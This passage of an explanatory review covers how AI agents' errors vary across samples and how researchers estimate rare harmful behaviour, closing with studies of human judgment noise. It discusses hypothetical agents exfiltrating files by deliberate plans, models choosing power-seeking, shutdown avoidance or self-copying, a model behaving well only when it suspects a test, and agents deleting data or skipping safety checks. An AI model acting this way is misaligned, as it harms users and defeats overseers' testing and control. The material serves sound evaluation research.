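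One author conceded in the discussion that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. The author wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that the paper had not studied whether errors within a single transcript are related. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper. He argued that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments, as they have been for overall model performance. Extrapolating is less justified here than for overall performance, because the trend with size differs between easy and hard questions and the optimiser models are tiny.

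Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the finding about variance but not the conclusion that organisations should worry more about accidents. Bias and variance can only be measured against a known right answer, and much of the work organisations give to models has none. Kinne is most concerned about outputs that stay consistent with one another while gradually drifting from the facts. With an answer key, this drift would appear as growing bias, but samples taken on a single day would not show it. Kinne founded VeracIQ, a method for detecting this kind of drift, and so has an interest in the argument. Another LessWrong post, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that error-incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

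### A rare plan counts as random error

The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the same squared-error formula that Hägele and colleagues apply to software tests. Suppose an outcome is either a success, scored 0, or a failure, scored 1, and a model fails on a given prompt with probability p. Its average score is p, so its squared bias is p². The variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to a total error of p. Therefore

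$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1-p$$

| Failure rate on the prompt | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 1% |

A model that decides by tossing a coin has an error-incoherence of 50%. A score near 100% means that the model rarely fails on a given prompt, but it doesn't measure whether the failures are aimless. An agent that copies confidential files to an outside server in 1% of its runs, following a careful hundred-step plan each time, would score 99%. If a million instances received that prompt, about 10,000 would carry out the plan, and the score would be the same whether they all used the same plan or 10,000 different ones.

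The score depends on how failures are distributed across prompts. Model A from the earlier example misbehaves in 1% of samples on every prompt and scores 99%, while model B always misbehaves on one prompt in 100 and scores 0%. It would still be a guess to say that B consistently pursues a wrong goal and A is a hot mess, because B's failure could be a simple misunderstanding and A's could be sabotage.

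To tell an accident from a plan, researchers would have to check whether the steps within each failed run serve a common purpose. There is reason to expect this in some runs, even if failures are rare, because one unlikely output early in a task can commit an agent to a course of action.

### Agents that repeat their mistakes

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested how consistently models fail on ordinary factual questions. Four models each answered 200 questions that required combining facts from several articles, which they could search for and read. Each model attempted every question ten times at temperature 0.7. Mehta counted a question as consistently wrong if the most common answer was wrong and the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. Such questions accounted for 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but only 25% of those of Llama 3.1 70B,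 an older and less accurate model. Mehta attributes this consistency to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a wrong path.

Some of those errors may have been correct answers marked wrong. Mehta checked the hardest questions that models had consistently got wrong and found that about 30% of the supposed errors were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Still, Claude was the most accurate of the four models and had the larger share of repeated errors in this comparison, so a model can fail rarely but consistently.

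Coding agents also repeat their mistakes. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested four models on 50 tasks and counted the tasks on which an agent's runs converged on the same wrong repair. There were 33 for Llama 4 and 19 for GPT-5. Seven tasks misled at least three of the models, which suggests that the task descriptions were easy to misread in a particular way.

Other tests found more variation. In *AgentLens* (2026), the model GLM-5.1 attempted 32 coding scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers chose a mid-range model because they expected its results to vary. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compared pairs of runs on simulated customer-service tasks. On one measure of similarity, pairs of successful runs scored 0.95 and pairs of failed runs scored 0.40, so the failures varied far more than the successes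 but were still partly alike.

These results don't contradict the finding about length. Mehta's agents took only about five steps per question, whereas the software agents in Hägele and colleagues' experiments could exchange up to 250 messages. The studies also compare different things. Two runs can reach the same wrong answer by different routes, and two different bugs can fail the same test. The results do rule out a general assumption that agents' failures are random, so a developer who sees one failure has to rerun the task to find out whether it is consistent or random.

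### Averaging answers and undoing acts

If errors vary between samples, averaging several samples should cancel out some of the errors. Hägele and colleagues tested this method, called ensembling, by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging the probabilities in groups of up to 32. With E answers in a group, variance fell to about 1/E of its original value, as theory predicts, and bias did not change. For example, on a yes-or-no question with a 30% failure rate, squared bias is 0.09 and variance is 0.21. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 0.021, so error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, falls from 70% to 19%.

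A user normally needs one answer, so the usual way to combine several is to take the majority. With 11 independent answers, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time if the failure rate is 30%, and about 92% of the time if it is 70%. Voting therefore raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong. In Mehta's experiment, a vote among three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 5 to 17 points in earlier work on questions that models answered without taking actions.

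Averaging works for questions because nobody has to act until all the answers are in. If ten agents have access to a company's only copy of a database and one deletes it, the data is lost even though the other nine left it alone. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about agents in general, noting that averaging over several attempts requires each one to start from the same state and that the outside world can rarely be reset. For example, a developer can restore a test machine between runs but can't take back an email that an agent has sent.

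Software could instead query several instances and carry out an irreversible step only if they all choose it. Mehta tested a similar rule that accepted an answer only when three runs produced it. The rule raised three of the four models' accuracy to 87–88%, but they answered only 54–62% of the questions. The fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, improved by about one point. Three runs also cost three times as much as one, which would add up over a task with hundreds of steps, though a developer could limit the check to irreversible steps.

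Requiring instances to agree gives little protection when they share a cause of error. If a misleading note in a shared file gives each of three instances a 90% chance of proposing to delete the database, all three will propose it 73% of the time.

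## Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Rerunning a task shows whether a failure is consistent or random, but only if a tester has already seen the failure. A thousand samples without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.3%. It takes about three million such samples to show that the rate is probably below one in a million, and even that rate can matter when a million instances are running.

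Researchers have tried to estimate such rates with far fewer samples. Some extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. Others sample from an altered model that misbehaves often, then correct for the alteration. Under favourable conditions, both approaches give estimates within about a factor of ten of the true rate, but the error can be much larger.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

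Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the per-prompt rate, which they call the elicitation probability. If pᵢ is the rate on prompt i, they define three measures of risk for n prompts:

- Worst-query risk is the highest per-prompt rate among them, max pᵢ.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose rate exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
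- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output if the model answers every prompt once, which is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

Model A shows the behaviour 1% of the time on every prompt, while model B shows it every time on one prompt in 100 and never on the rest. The two models differ on the first two measures but not on the third.

| For 100 random prompts | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 1% | usually 100%, otherwise 0 |
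| Behaviour frequency, threshold 50% | 0 | 1% on average |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% on average |

All three depend heavily on the prompts with the highest rates, and a small test contains few of those. Jones and colleagues fill the gap with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind estimates of hundred-year floods. Their method has five steps:

1. Measure the rate p for each prompt in the test.
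2. Convert each rate to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test prompts score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line to those ten points: log(share) = aψ + b.
5. To forecast the worst of n prompts, set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

When rates are written as powers of ten, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the exponent by the same amount. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a rate of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a rate of 10⁻⁴, which divides the exponent by 1.5. On a straight line, the exponent would then fall to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts (a rate of 0.2%) and 1.78 at 100,000 (1.7%). A tester who ran the first 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

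### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They ran the tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before alignment training. These models all date from 2024 and are now several generations old. Counting bad answers would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments they calculated the exact probability that the tested model would produce one particular sentence containing the information.

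In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all the test sizes, 72% did, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Low forecasts are dangerous because they give developers false confidence. For behaviour frequency, the baseline's average error was between 3.3 and 4.0 orders of magnitude, compared with about 0.8 for the line. A slight underestimate of how fast the worst rates climb leads to a huge underestimate of how many prompts cross a threshold.

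A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku used real repeated sampling, with at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. It checked only whether an answer contained a telling keyword. The method correctly predicted whether the highest rate would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

The results on misaligned choices are closer to the question of values. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for different jobs and personalities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered two-option questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 against 0.18, in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had pushed the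 probability above 50%. In those cases, forecasts of how many system prompts would lead the model to make a misaligned choice were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the baseline.

Those questions were synthetic, and picking an option on a form is weak evidence of what a model would do with real access to its own weights. But the experiment shows that a harmless-looking change of job description can move an instance into the tail, and that testing a small sample of job descriptions gives some warning.

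The method also works only if risk rises gradually from ordinary prompts to the worst ones. If model B's harmful prompt were one in 100,000 instead of one in 100, a test of 1,000 prompts would very probably find a rate of zero on every one, leaving no slope to extrapolate. A model with a hidden trigger would pose the same problem. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones takes six. They expect the trend to continue that far, but checking would require generating the billion prompts.

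### Sampling from an altered model

Forecasting from the riskiest prompts requires a rate for each one, and a rate of one in 100,000 is expensive to measure by counting. Importance sampling is an old statistical shortcut for this. The tester draws N answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often and gives each a weight:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

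Here p(y) is the probability of answer y under the original model, q(y) is its probability under the altered one, and h(y) is 1 if the answer is bad and 0 if not. A tester with access to both models can calculate p(y) and q(y) by multiplying the probabilities each model assigns to the tokens in y.

Suppose a model can tell a user to sign the unread safety report in only two ways.

| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
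| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sign it" | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| "Go ahead" | 0.00004 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| Any safe answer | 0.99988 | 0.5 | about 2, but h = 0 |

The true rate is 0.00012, or about one in 8,300. A hundred samples from the original model would contain no bad answer 99% of the time. A hundred from the altered model would contain about 40 bad answers of the first kind and 10 of the second, which gives an estimate of (40 × 0.0002 + 10 × 0.0004) / 100 = 0.00012.

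The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the altered model covers the different ways to fail. If that model produced "Go ahead" with a probability of only 0.00001, the answer would have a weight of 4. About 999 batches in 1,000 would not contain it, and their estimates would be near 0.00008, a third too low. The remaining batch would give about 0.04, more than 300 times too high. The average over all batches would still be correct, but that doesn't help a tester who runs only one.

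Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to harmful answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a copy of the model by shifting its internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They also blended the copy with the original, because a copy that drifts too far produces answers the original would never give.

The first experiment measured how often ordinary sampling produces harmful answers. It used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, with no added tricks to get past a model's safeguards, and compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers drawn at temperature 1. Another model graded the answers.

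| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request the same whether one of its answers was harmful or 9,000 were, so it is not a rate of harm, but it shows that a refusal is often just the most likely of several answers. It also shows that a ranking of models can depend on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but not after 1,000. Olmo's result is more encouraging. It gave no harmful answer to about 257 of the 313 requests, which puts its rate of harmful answers on each of those below roughly 0.03%.

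Importance sampling matched brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also tested the method on flattery and made-up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each, and it worked for both. It saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest.

The researchers could check only estimates large enough to measure by brute-force sampling, and they left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had found nothing. Even with ten hits in 10,000, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and nothing in it confirms figures that small.

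### What harmless rewording does to a rare rate

Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. The rewordings often changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording, and the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from one in 5,000 to 45%.

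These are the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical one has a smaller effect. Brute force can't confirm the low starting figures, but the high figures are easy to check, and ordinary sampling on the worst rewordings quickly found harmful answers. A tester who measured the original wording very precisely would have learned almost nothing about the risk from a user who phrased the same request differently. Wording also changed moral verdicts more than sampling did, but there the difference was a matter of percentage points.

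Estimates for many wordings can still support a forecast. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose rate is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

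### Fewer samples and rarer events

Several groups have since tried to improve these estimates. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) uses an altered model that rarely refuses, as Angell and colleagues did, but samples from a series of mixtures of that model and the original. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the rate of harmful responses falls roughly in a straight line as the original's share increases. If the rate is 10% when the mixture is 60% original, 1% at 70% and 0.1% at 80%, extending the line gives an estimate of 0.001% for the original.

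Pernice and Aranguri tried this on the small model Qwen 3 4B, using requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100. They tried to separate the requests that the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would never answer. Their method sorted the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs, and it beat importance sampling. This doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are, because a method whose estimates were all ten times too low would sort the requests just as well. They also acknowledge that the straight line is an observation and that they have no theory of when it will hold.

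Methods built from examples of the bad behaviour have a further problem, because those examples are also rare. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this by adjusting the weights of a copy of the model towards a behaviour that accompanies the failure and is easier to measure. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, that behaviour could be issuing the delete command alone. The search may find many attempts that fail for lack of permission, which only wastes samples. Missing a real route to the failure is worse, because it makes the estimate too low.

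For simple events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, such as a given token appearing, Yang and colleagues' method was more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the compute used to adjust the weights. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, a model of about 120 million parameters, 95% of estimates for the rarest events fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference value on average. Reliable reference values for events this rare are unusual, and the researchers obtained them by choosing small models and artificial events. No such value exists for a spontaneous act of sabotage by a leading model.

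Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt methods from statistical physics in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* and describe the field as still in its infancy. When Yang and colleagues tried that approach on events rarer than about one in 100,000, they found none.

### PosteriorBench

The saving from importance sampling depends on whether the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. It used a billion short answers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, with 50 million answers to each of 20 ordinary user prompts. A simple text search picked out the answers with some unusual feature, such as a swear word, a Chinese character or a mention of goblins. This gave 21 tasks in which the behaviour's rate was known, ranging from one in 100,000 to one in ten, along with real examples of each behaviour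 to compare with those from an altered model.

No method was both efficient and faithful. Writing special instructions or shifting the model's internal activity took little computing, but the answers looked unlike the original model's own rare ones, and they improved little beyond about 100,000 model runs. Training a copy on real examples eventually worked better, but it took around a million runs to catch up with the other two. Shifting internal activity, the technique that Angell and colleagues use, succeeded on 12 of 21 tasks. Success depended more on the behaviour than on its rarity, as the technique always worked for swearing and never for goblins. Angell and colleagues' good results on refusals may therefore not carry over to other kinds of misconduct.

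Xun and colleagues also used the altered models to estimate the rates. The best method was off by a factor of three to four on average, and the best low-compute method by a factor of 20 to 90. Estimates were close when the altered model matched the original well. Otherwise they were mostly too low, as in the "Go ahead" example.

At these rates, counting how often the behaviour appears in ordinary answers would have worked better. The most accurate method used about four million model runs, and four million ordinary answers would contain even the rarest behaviour about 40 times, enough to estimate its rate to within a third or so. Importance sampling would be worth using only for much rarer behaviour, where its estimates are hard to check.

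The low-compute methods also matched poorly on larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. On two behaviours that another model had to recognise, including falsely claiming to have a body, every method did worse than on the main tasks.

### Estimating a rate without finding a failure

If no one can produce an example of a failure, importance sampling estimates its probability as zero. The Alignment Research Center wants methods that work even then. Its main worry is a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a model would presumably fail to recognise a test occasionally, so its rate of catastrophic behaviour would be higher than an honest model's, though perhaps far too low for sampling to reveal.

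One approach is to estimate the probability from the model's internals, without having to find an input that triggers the behaviour. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. This estimate depends entirely on the assumption of independence. If a single cause activates all 20, the probability could be as high as one in 100, and Knight and Leveson's programs showed how easily a shared cause goes unnoticed.

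Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this into a test with known answers, which they call low-probability estimation. They asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. The model ran at temperature zero, so they measured how rare an output was across prompts, not across repeated samples from one prompt. They ran three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion inputs each to find target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities from 65,536 runs.

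Searching for inputs that produce the token, and reweighting them, worked best. The best method based on the model's internals splits its final internal state into two parts, assumes they vary independently, and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 observations can stand in for about 4.3 billion. This method beat ordinary sampling.

Wu and Hilton still see a case for the internal approach. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone can estimate how often that output occurs by treating the outputs as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds evidence that search has limits even on this kind of task. For the rarest targets, search often finds no triggering input and estimates zero, while the internal method tends to overestimate. For a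 catastrophic behaviour, an overestimate is less harmful than an underestimate because it wastes an auditor's time rather than hiding a risk.

### Graders, access and realistic prompts

A small rate of grading error matters little when failures are common, but false alarms can outnumber real failures when those are rare. If a grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, and each request is sampled 10,000 times, a perfectly safe model will appear to give at least one harmful answer on 63% of requests. Olmo's figure was 17.9%, which suggests that the grader wrongly flagged fewer than about one in 50,000 of its answers, if the false alarms were spread evenly. This doesn't establish how many of the other models' flagged answers were actually harmful.

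Importance sampling is even more sensitive to grading errors. In the example of the safety report, a safe answer has a weight of about 2. If the grader mistakes one safe answer in a batch of 100 for a bad one, the error adds 0.02 to the estimate, more than 160 times the true rate. People can read the flagged answers and remove false alarms, but they can't read everything the grader passed. Angell and colleagues point out that a capable misaligned model could do harm that a grader fails to recognise. The estimate also depends on the cut-off score for harm. Angell and colleagues counted a score of 0.75 or more out of 1 as harmful, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) includes tests with progressively lower cut-offs of this kind.

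Most of this work used small open-weight models, because importance sampling requires token probabilities and a way to alter the model. Developers have both for their own models, but outside auditors usually have neither. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only the model's answers, and covers 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method moves through prompts that cause steadily more severe behaviour, estimates the probability of reaching each level from the one before, and multiplies these probabilities. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, then one prompt in a million reaches the sixth. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model uses extreme amounts of computing resources.

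The method suits that behaviour because it comes in degrees. But an agent either deletes a database or doesn't, and a run in which it doesn't may not show how close it came. The prompts are also artificial. Another language model generates them from random numbers, so the resulting probability applies to prompts generated this way and not to those that people send.

Nearly all of these studies have the same gap, because their prompts are not a representative sample of real use. StrongREJECT consists of requests for harm, and Jones and colleagues' queries came from a model instructed to seek dangerous information. Suppose that in real use one prompt in ten million has a 10% chance of producing harmful output, and every other prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance. The rare prompts would then cause 10 of every 11 harmful outputs, and an error in estimating how common they are would matter more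 than any refinement of the sampling. Developers can draw test prompts from past usage, as Jones and colleagues suggest, but those prompts won't cover attackers who adapt or new uses of the model.

### Long agent tasks

Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason first. Agents produce far more text, and importance sampling gets worse with length because an answer's weight is a product over all its tokens:

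$$\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \prod_{\ell} \frac{p(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell})}{q(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell})}$$

If the altered model makes each token of an answer 1% less likely than the original does, the answer's weight after 1,000 tokens is (1/0.99)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 23,000. A few such answers can dominate the estimate, and most batches will contain none of them. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the altered model write only the opening of an answer before the original takes over. This helps if the opening determines whether the answer is harmful, as it often does with a refusal, but it helps less if an agent goes wrong late in a task, such as at step 80.

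An agent's surroundings also affect what it does. Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user's replies to estimate the risk of a long conversation. Testing an agent would also require simulating websites, files and other agents. The estimate would then apply to failures in the simulation, which may lack the conditions that cause failures in real use.

Testers could estimate the rate of a rare behaviour with fewer runs by splitting it into stages and multiplying the probability of each stage. Suppose an agent comes across an administrator's password in one run in 1,000, and misuses it to delete data in one in 1,000 of the runs that a tester restarts from that point. The agent would then delete data by this route in one run in a million, and the tester could estimate that rate with tens of thousands of runs instead of tens of millions. But the tester has to think of the route first,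 and the estimate excludes cases where the agent deletes data without needing a password.

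## Human inconsistency between occasions and model inconsistency between samples

People also sometimes judge the same case differently the second time. Fingerprint examiners changed about one decision in ten when they saw the same prints again, and people who rated the same moral dilemmas a week apart reversed about one verdict in seven. Some models vary less when given the same prompt again. But a model's lasting peculiarities affect the decisions of every instance, whereas a person's affect only their own.

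### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein study unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that bias is the average of the errors and noise is their variability, which is the same split statisticians make between bias and variance. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein found that underwriters at one insurance company set premiums for the same customers that typically differed by 55%, about five times as much as most of the staff and executives expected.

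They divide noise into three parts. Level noise is the difference between people's averages, as when one criminal judge gives longer sentences overall than another. Stable pattern noise comes from lasting differences in how people react to particular cases, such as a judge being unusually harsh on robbers but lenient on fraudsters. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

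If each part is a standard deviation, their squares add up:

$$\text{System noise}^2 = \text{Level noise}^2 + \text{Stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{Occasion noise}^2$$

Suppose a court has two judges, Adams and Brown, who hear two kinds of case. Averaged over many days, their sentences in months are:

| | Robbery | Fraud | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge Adams | 62 | 26 | 44 |
| Judge Brown | 38 | 34 | 36 |
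| Court average | 50 | 30 | 40 |

Adams is 4 months above the court average and Brown is 4 below, so level noise is 4 months. If that were their only difference, Adams would give 54 months for robbery and 34 for fraud. Adams actually gives 8 months more for robbery and 8 fewer for fraud, and Brown's sentences differ by the same amounts in the opposite directions, so stable pattern noise is 8 months. If occasion noise, the day-to-day variation in each judge's sentences for the same case, has a standard deviation of one month, system noise is √(16 + 64 + 1) = 9 months. Removing the occasion noise would reduce system noise only to 8.9 months.

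Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein expect stable pattern noise to be the largest part of the noise in most settings, and occasion noise often to be a small part. They call this ranking tentative and give asylum decisions as an exception, because most of the noise there is probably level noise.

### Giving people the same case twice

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners about seven months after a first test. Each examiner compared 25 pairs of prints from that test without being told they had seen them before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90.1% of their decisions that the prints came from different fingers. Most of the decisions that changed became inconclusive. The changes were concentrated on certain pairs, and many seem to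 have happened because examiners had to put borderline cases into one category or another. The researchers chose difficult pairs, so the figures don't describe all fingerprint work.

Examiners repeated 30% of the decisions in which they had wrongly excluded a true match. In four cases an examiner had matched prints from different fingers, and none of them repeated the mistake. This is weak evidence that false matches recur less often, because even if they recurred 30% of the time, there would be a 24% chance that none of the four did. But no two examiners in the first test had made a false match on the same pair, so a second examiner would have had a good chance of catching each one. A second examiner would be less likely to catch wrong exclusions, because 85% of examiners made at least one, often on the same pairs.

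Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how much people's moral judgments vary between occasions. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants rated each action from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), then rated it again 6 to 8 days later with the characters' names changed. Their ratings changed 49% of the time and crossed the midpoint, giving the opposite verdict, 14% of the time. The reversal rate ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas, and the average reversal was a shift of more than 3.5 points. The correlation between the two ratings averaged 0.66.

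These reversals were spread widely across participants, not confined to a careless few. If every rating had the same 14% chance of reversing, about 40% of people would have reversed none of their six verdicts; in fact, 46% reversed none.

The changes also don't look like people changing their minds for good reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same people back for a third session, and 241 gave usable answers. Verdicts changed through reflection should have lasted, but people who had reversed a verdict had about five times the odds of reversing one again. Less than a fifth of the changes came from people who reported changing their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. A person who is nearly undecided about a dilemma would behave this way, much like a model whose two leading answers have almost equal probabilities. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider another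 explanation, that people filling in an online form may not take hypothetical deaths as seriously as real ones, so real verdicts might be steadier.

In an earlier study, Helzer and colleagues asked for yes-or-no verdicts on five such actions, at least eight days apart, and also found a correlation of 0.66. But they compared each person's average over all the dilemmas, which should be more stable than a single rating, so the two figures measure different things. Agreement with general moral statements isn't clearly more stable than verdicts on cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two retests of a questionnaire on five moral concerns, such as fairness and loyalty, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 in one and 0.46 to 0.75 in the other.

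When sessions are days apart, noise can be hard to distinguish from a real change in values. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants decide which of two patients should get a kidney, and six of the scenarios appear several times within a session and again in later sessions. If someone's answers differ as much within one session as between sessions, there is little reason to think their values have changed.

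Researchers can also measure lasting differences between people directly. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), each participant rated 30 emotional scenarios on 17 dimensions. The researchers split each person's scenarios into two halves and compared how that person departed from the consensus in each. The two halves correlated at 0.66, but at about zero when the researchers shuffled the participants' identities. Much of the disagreement between people therefore came from consistent personal differences, although a mood that lasted through the rating session would produce the same result.

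### A trait as a distribution

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat even a judgment made only once as one of many that the person could have made. The personality psychologist William Fleeson similarly describes a trait as a distribution of momentary states. Outgoing and reserved people can both be quiet or talkative, but they differ in how often, so one quiet evening is poor evidence that someone has become reserved. Describing a model's values by the distribution of its outputs applies the same idea.

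A person's states follow one another, however, while a model's samples can come from thousands of instances at once. Fisher and colleagues (2018) warn that variation across people need not match variation within one person over time. For example, people who exercise a lot tend to have lower resting heart rates, but anyone's heart rate rises during exercise. To learn how much a particular person varies, researchers have to observe that person repeatedly.

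This problem mostly disappears for new instances of a model given the same prompt. If the weights, settings and serving software stay the same, a thousand samples taken at once come from the same distribution as a thousand taken over a month. One instance's answers are then good evidence about what another is likely to do.

The problem returns once instances have histories of their own. Suppose half of a company's agents have a note in their context that deadlines matter more than checks, and the note makes them skip a safety check 10% of the time. The other agents never skip it. The average across agents is 5%, but no agent has a 5% rate. Restarting one agent many times from its current context would give a rate of either 10% or zero. These differences resemble level and pattern noise between people because they persist as long as the note stays in the context.

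### Repeat noise in model judges

*Noise* proposes a noise audit, in which an organisation has several employees judge the same cases independently and then measures how much their answers vary. Researchers can run a similar audit on model judges, language models that grade other models' answers.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four model judges, all older versions of Gemini or Claude, ten times on the same material at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, each judge compared ten models' answers with a fixed reference answer. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, had a flip rate of 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once. As with the fingerprint examiners, most of the inconsistency came from a minority of close cases.

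This noise mostly averaged out in the main judge's overall rankings. The groups of top-ranked models that Ayyagari tracked had the same members in all ten runs, though neighbouring models in the middle of the ranking could swap places. Switching to another judge made more difference. Ayyagari checked 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in every run of the main judge, but only eight held for every judge that tested them. Part of that drop came from the other judges' inconsistency between runs.

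The differences between judges correspond to level and pattern noise. Average scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions graded from 1 to 10, varied by about 2 points depending on the judge. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Sonnet judges ranked 18–29% of model pairs in opposite orders. Some of this may have come from a length limit that cut off the longer answers. Ayyagari, who works at Google, ran all four judges on Google's cloud platform, so the experiment can't separate instability in the models from instability caused by the way the platform runs them.

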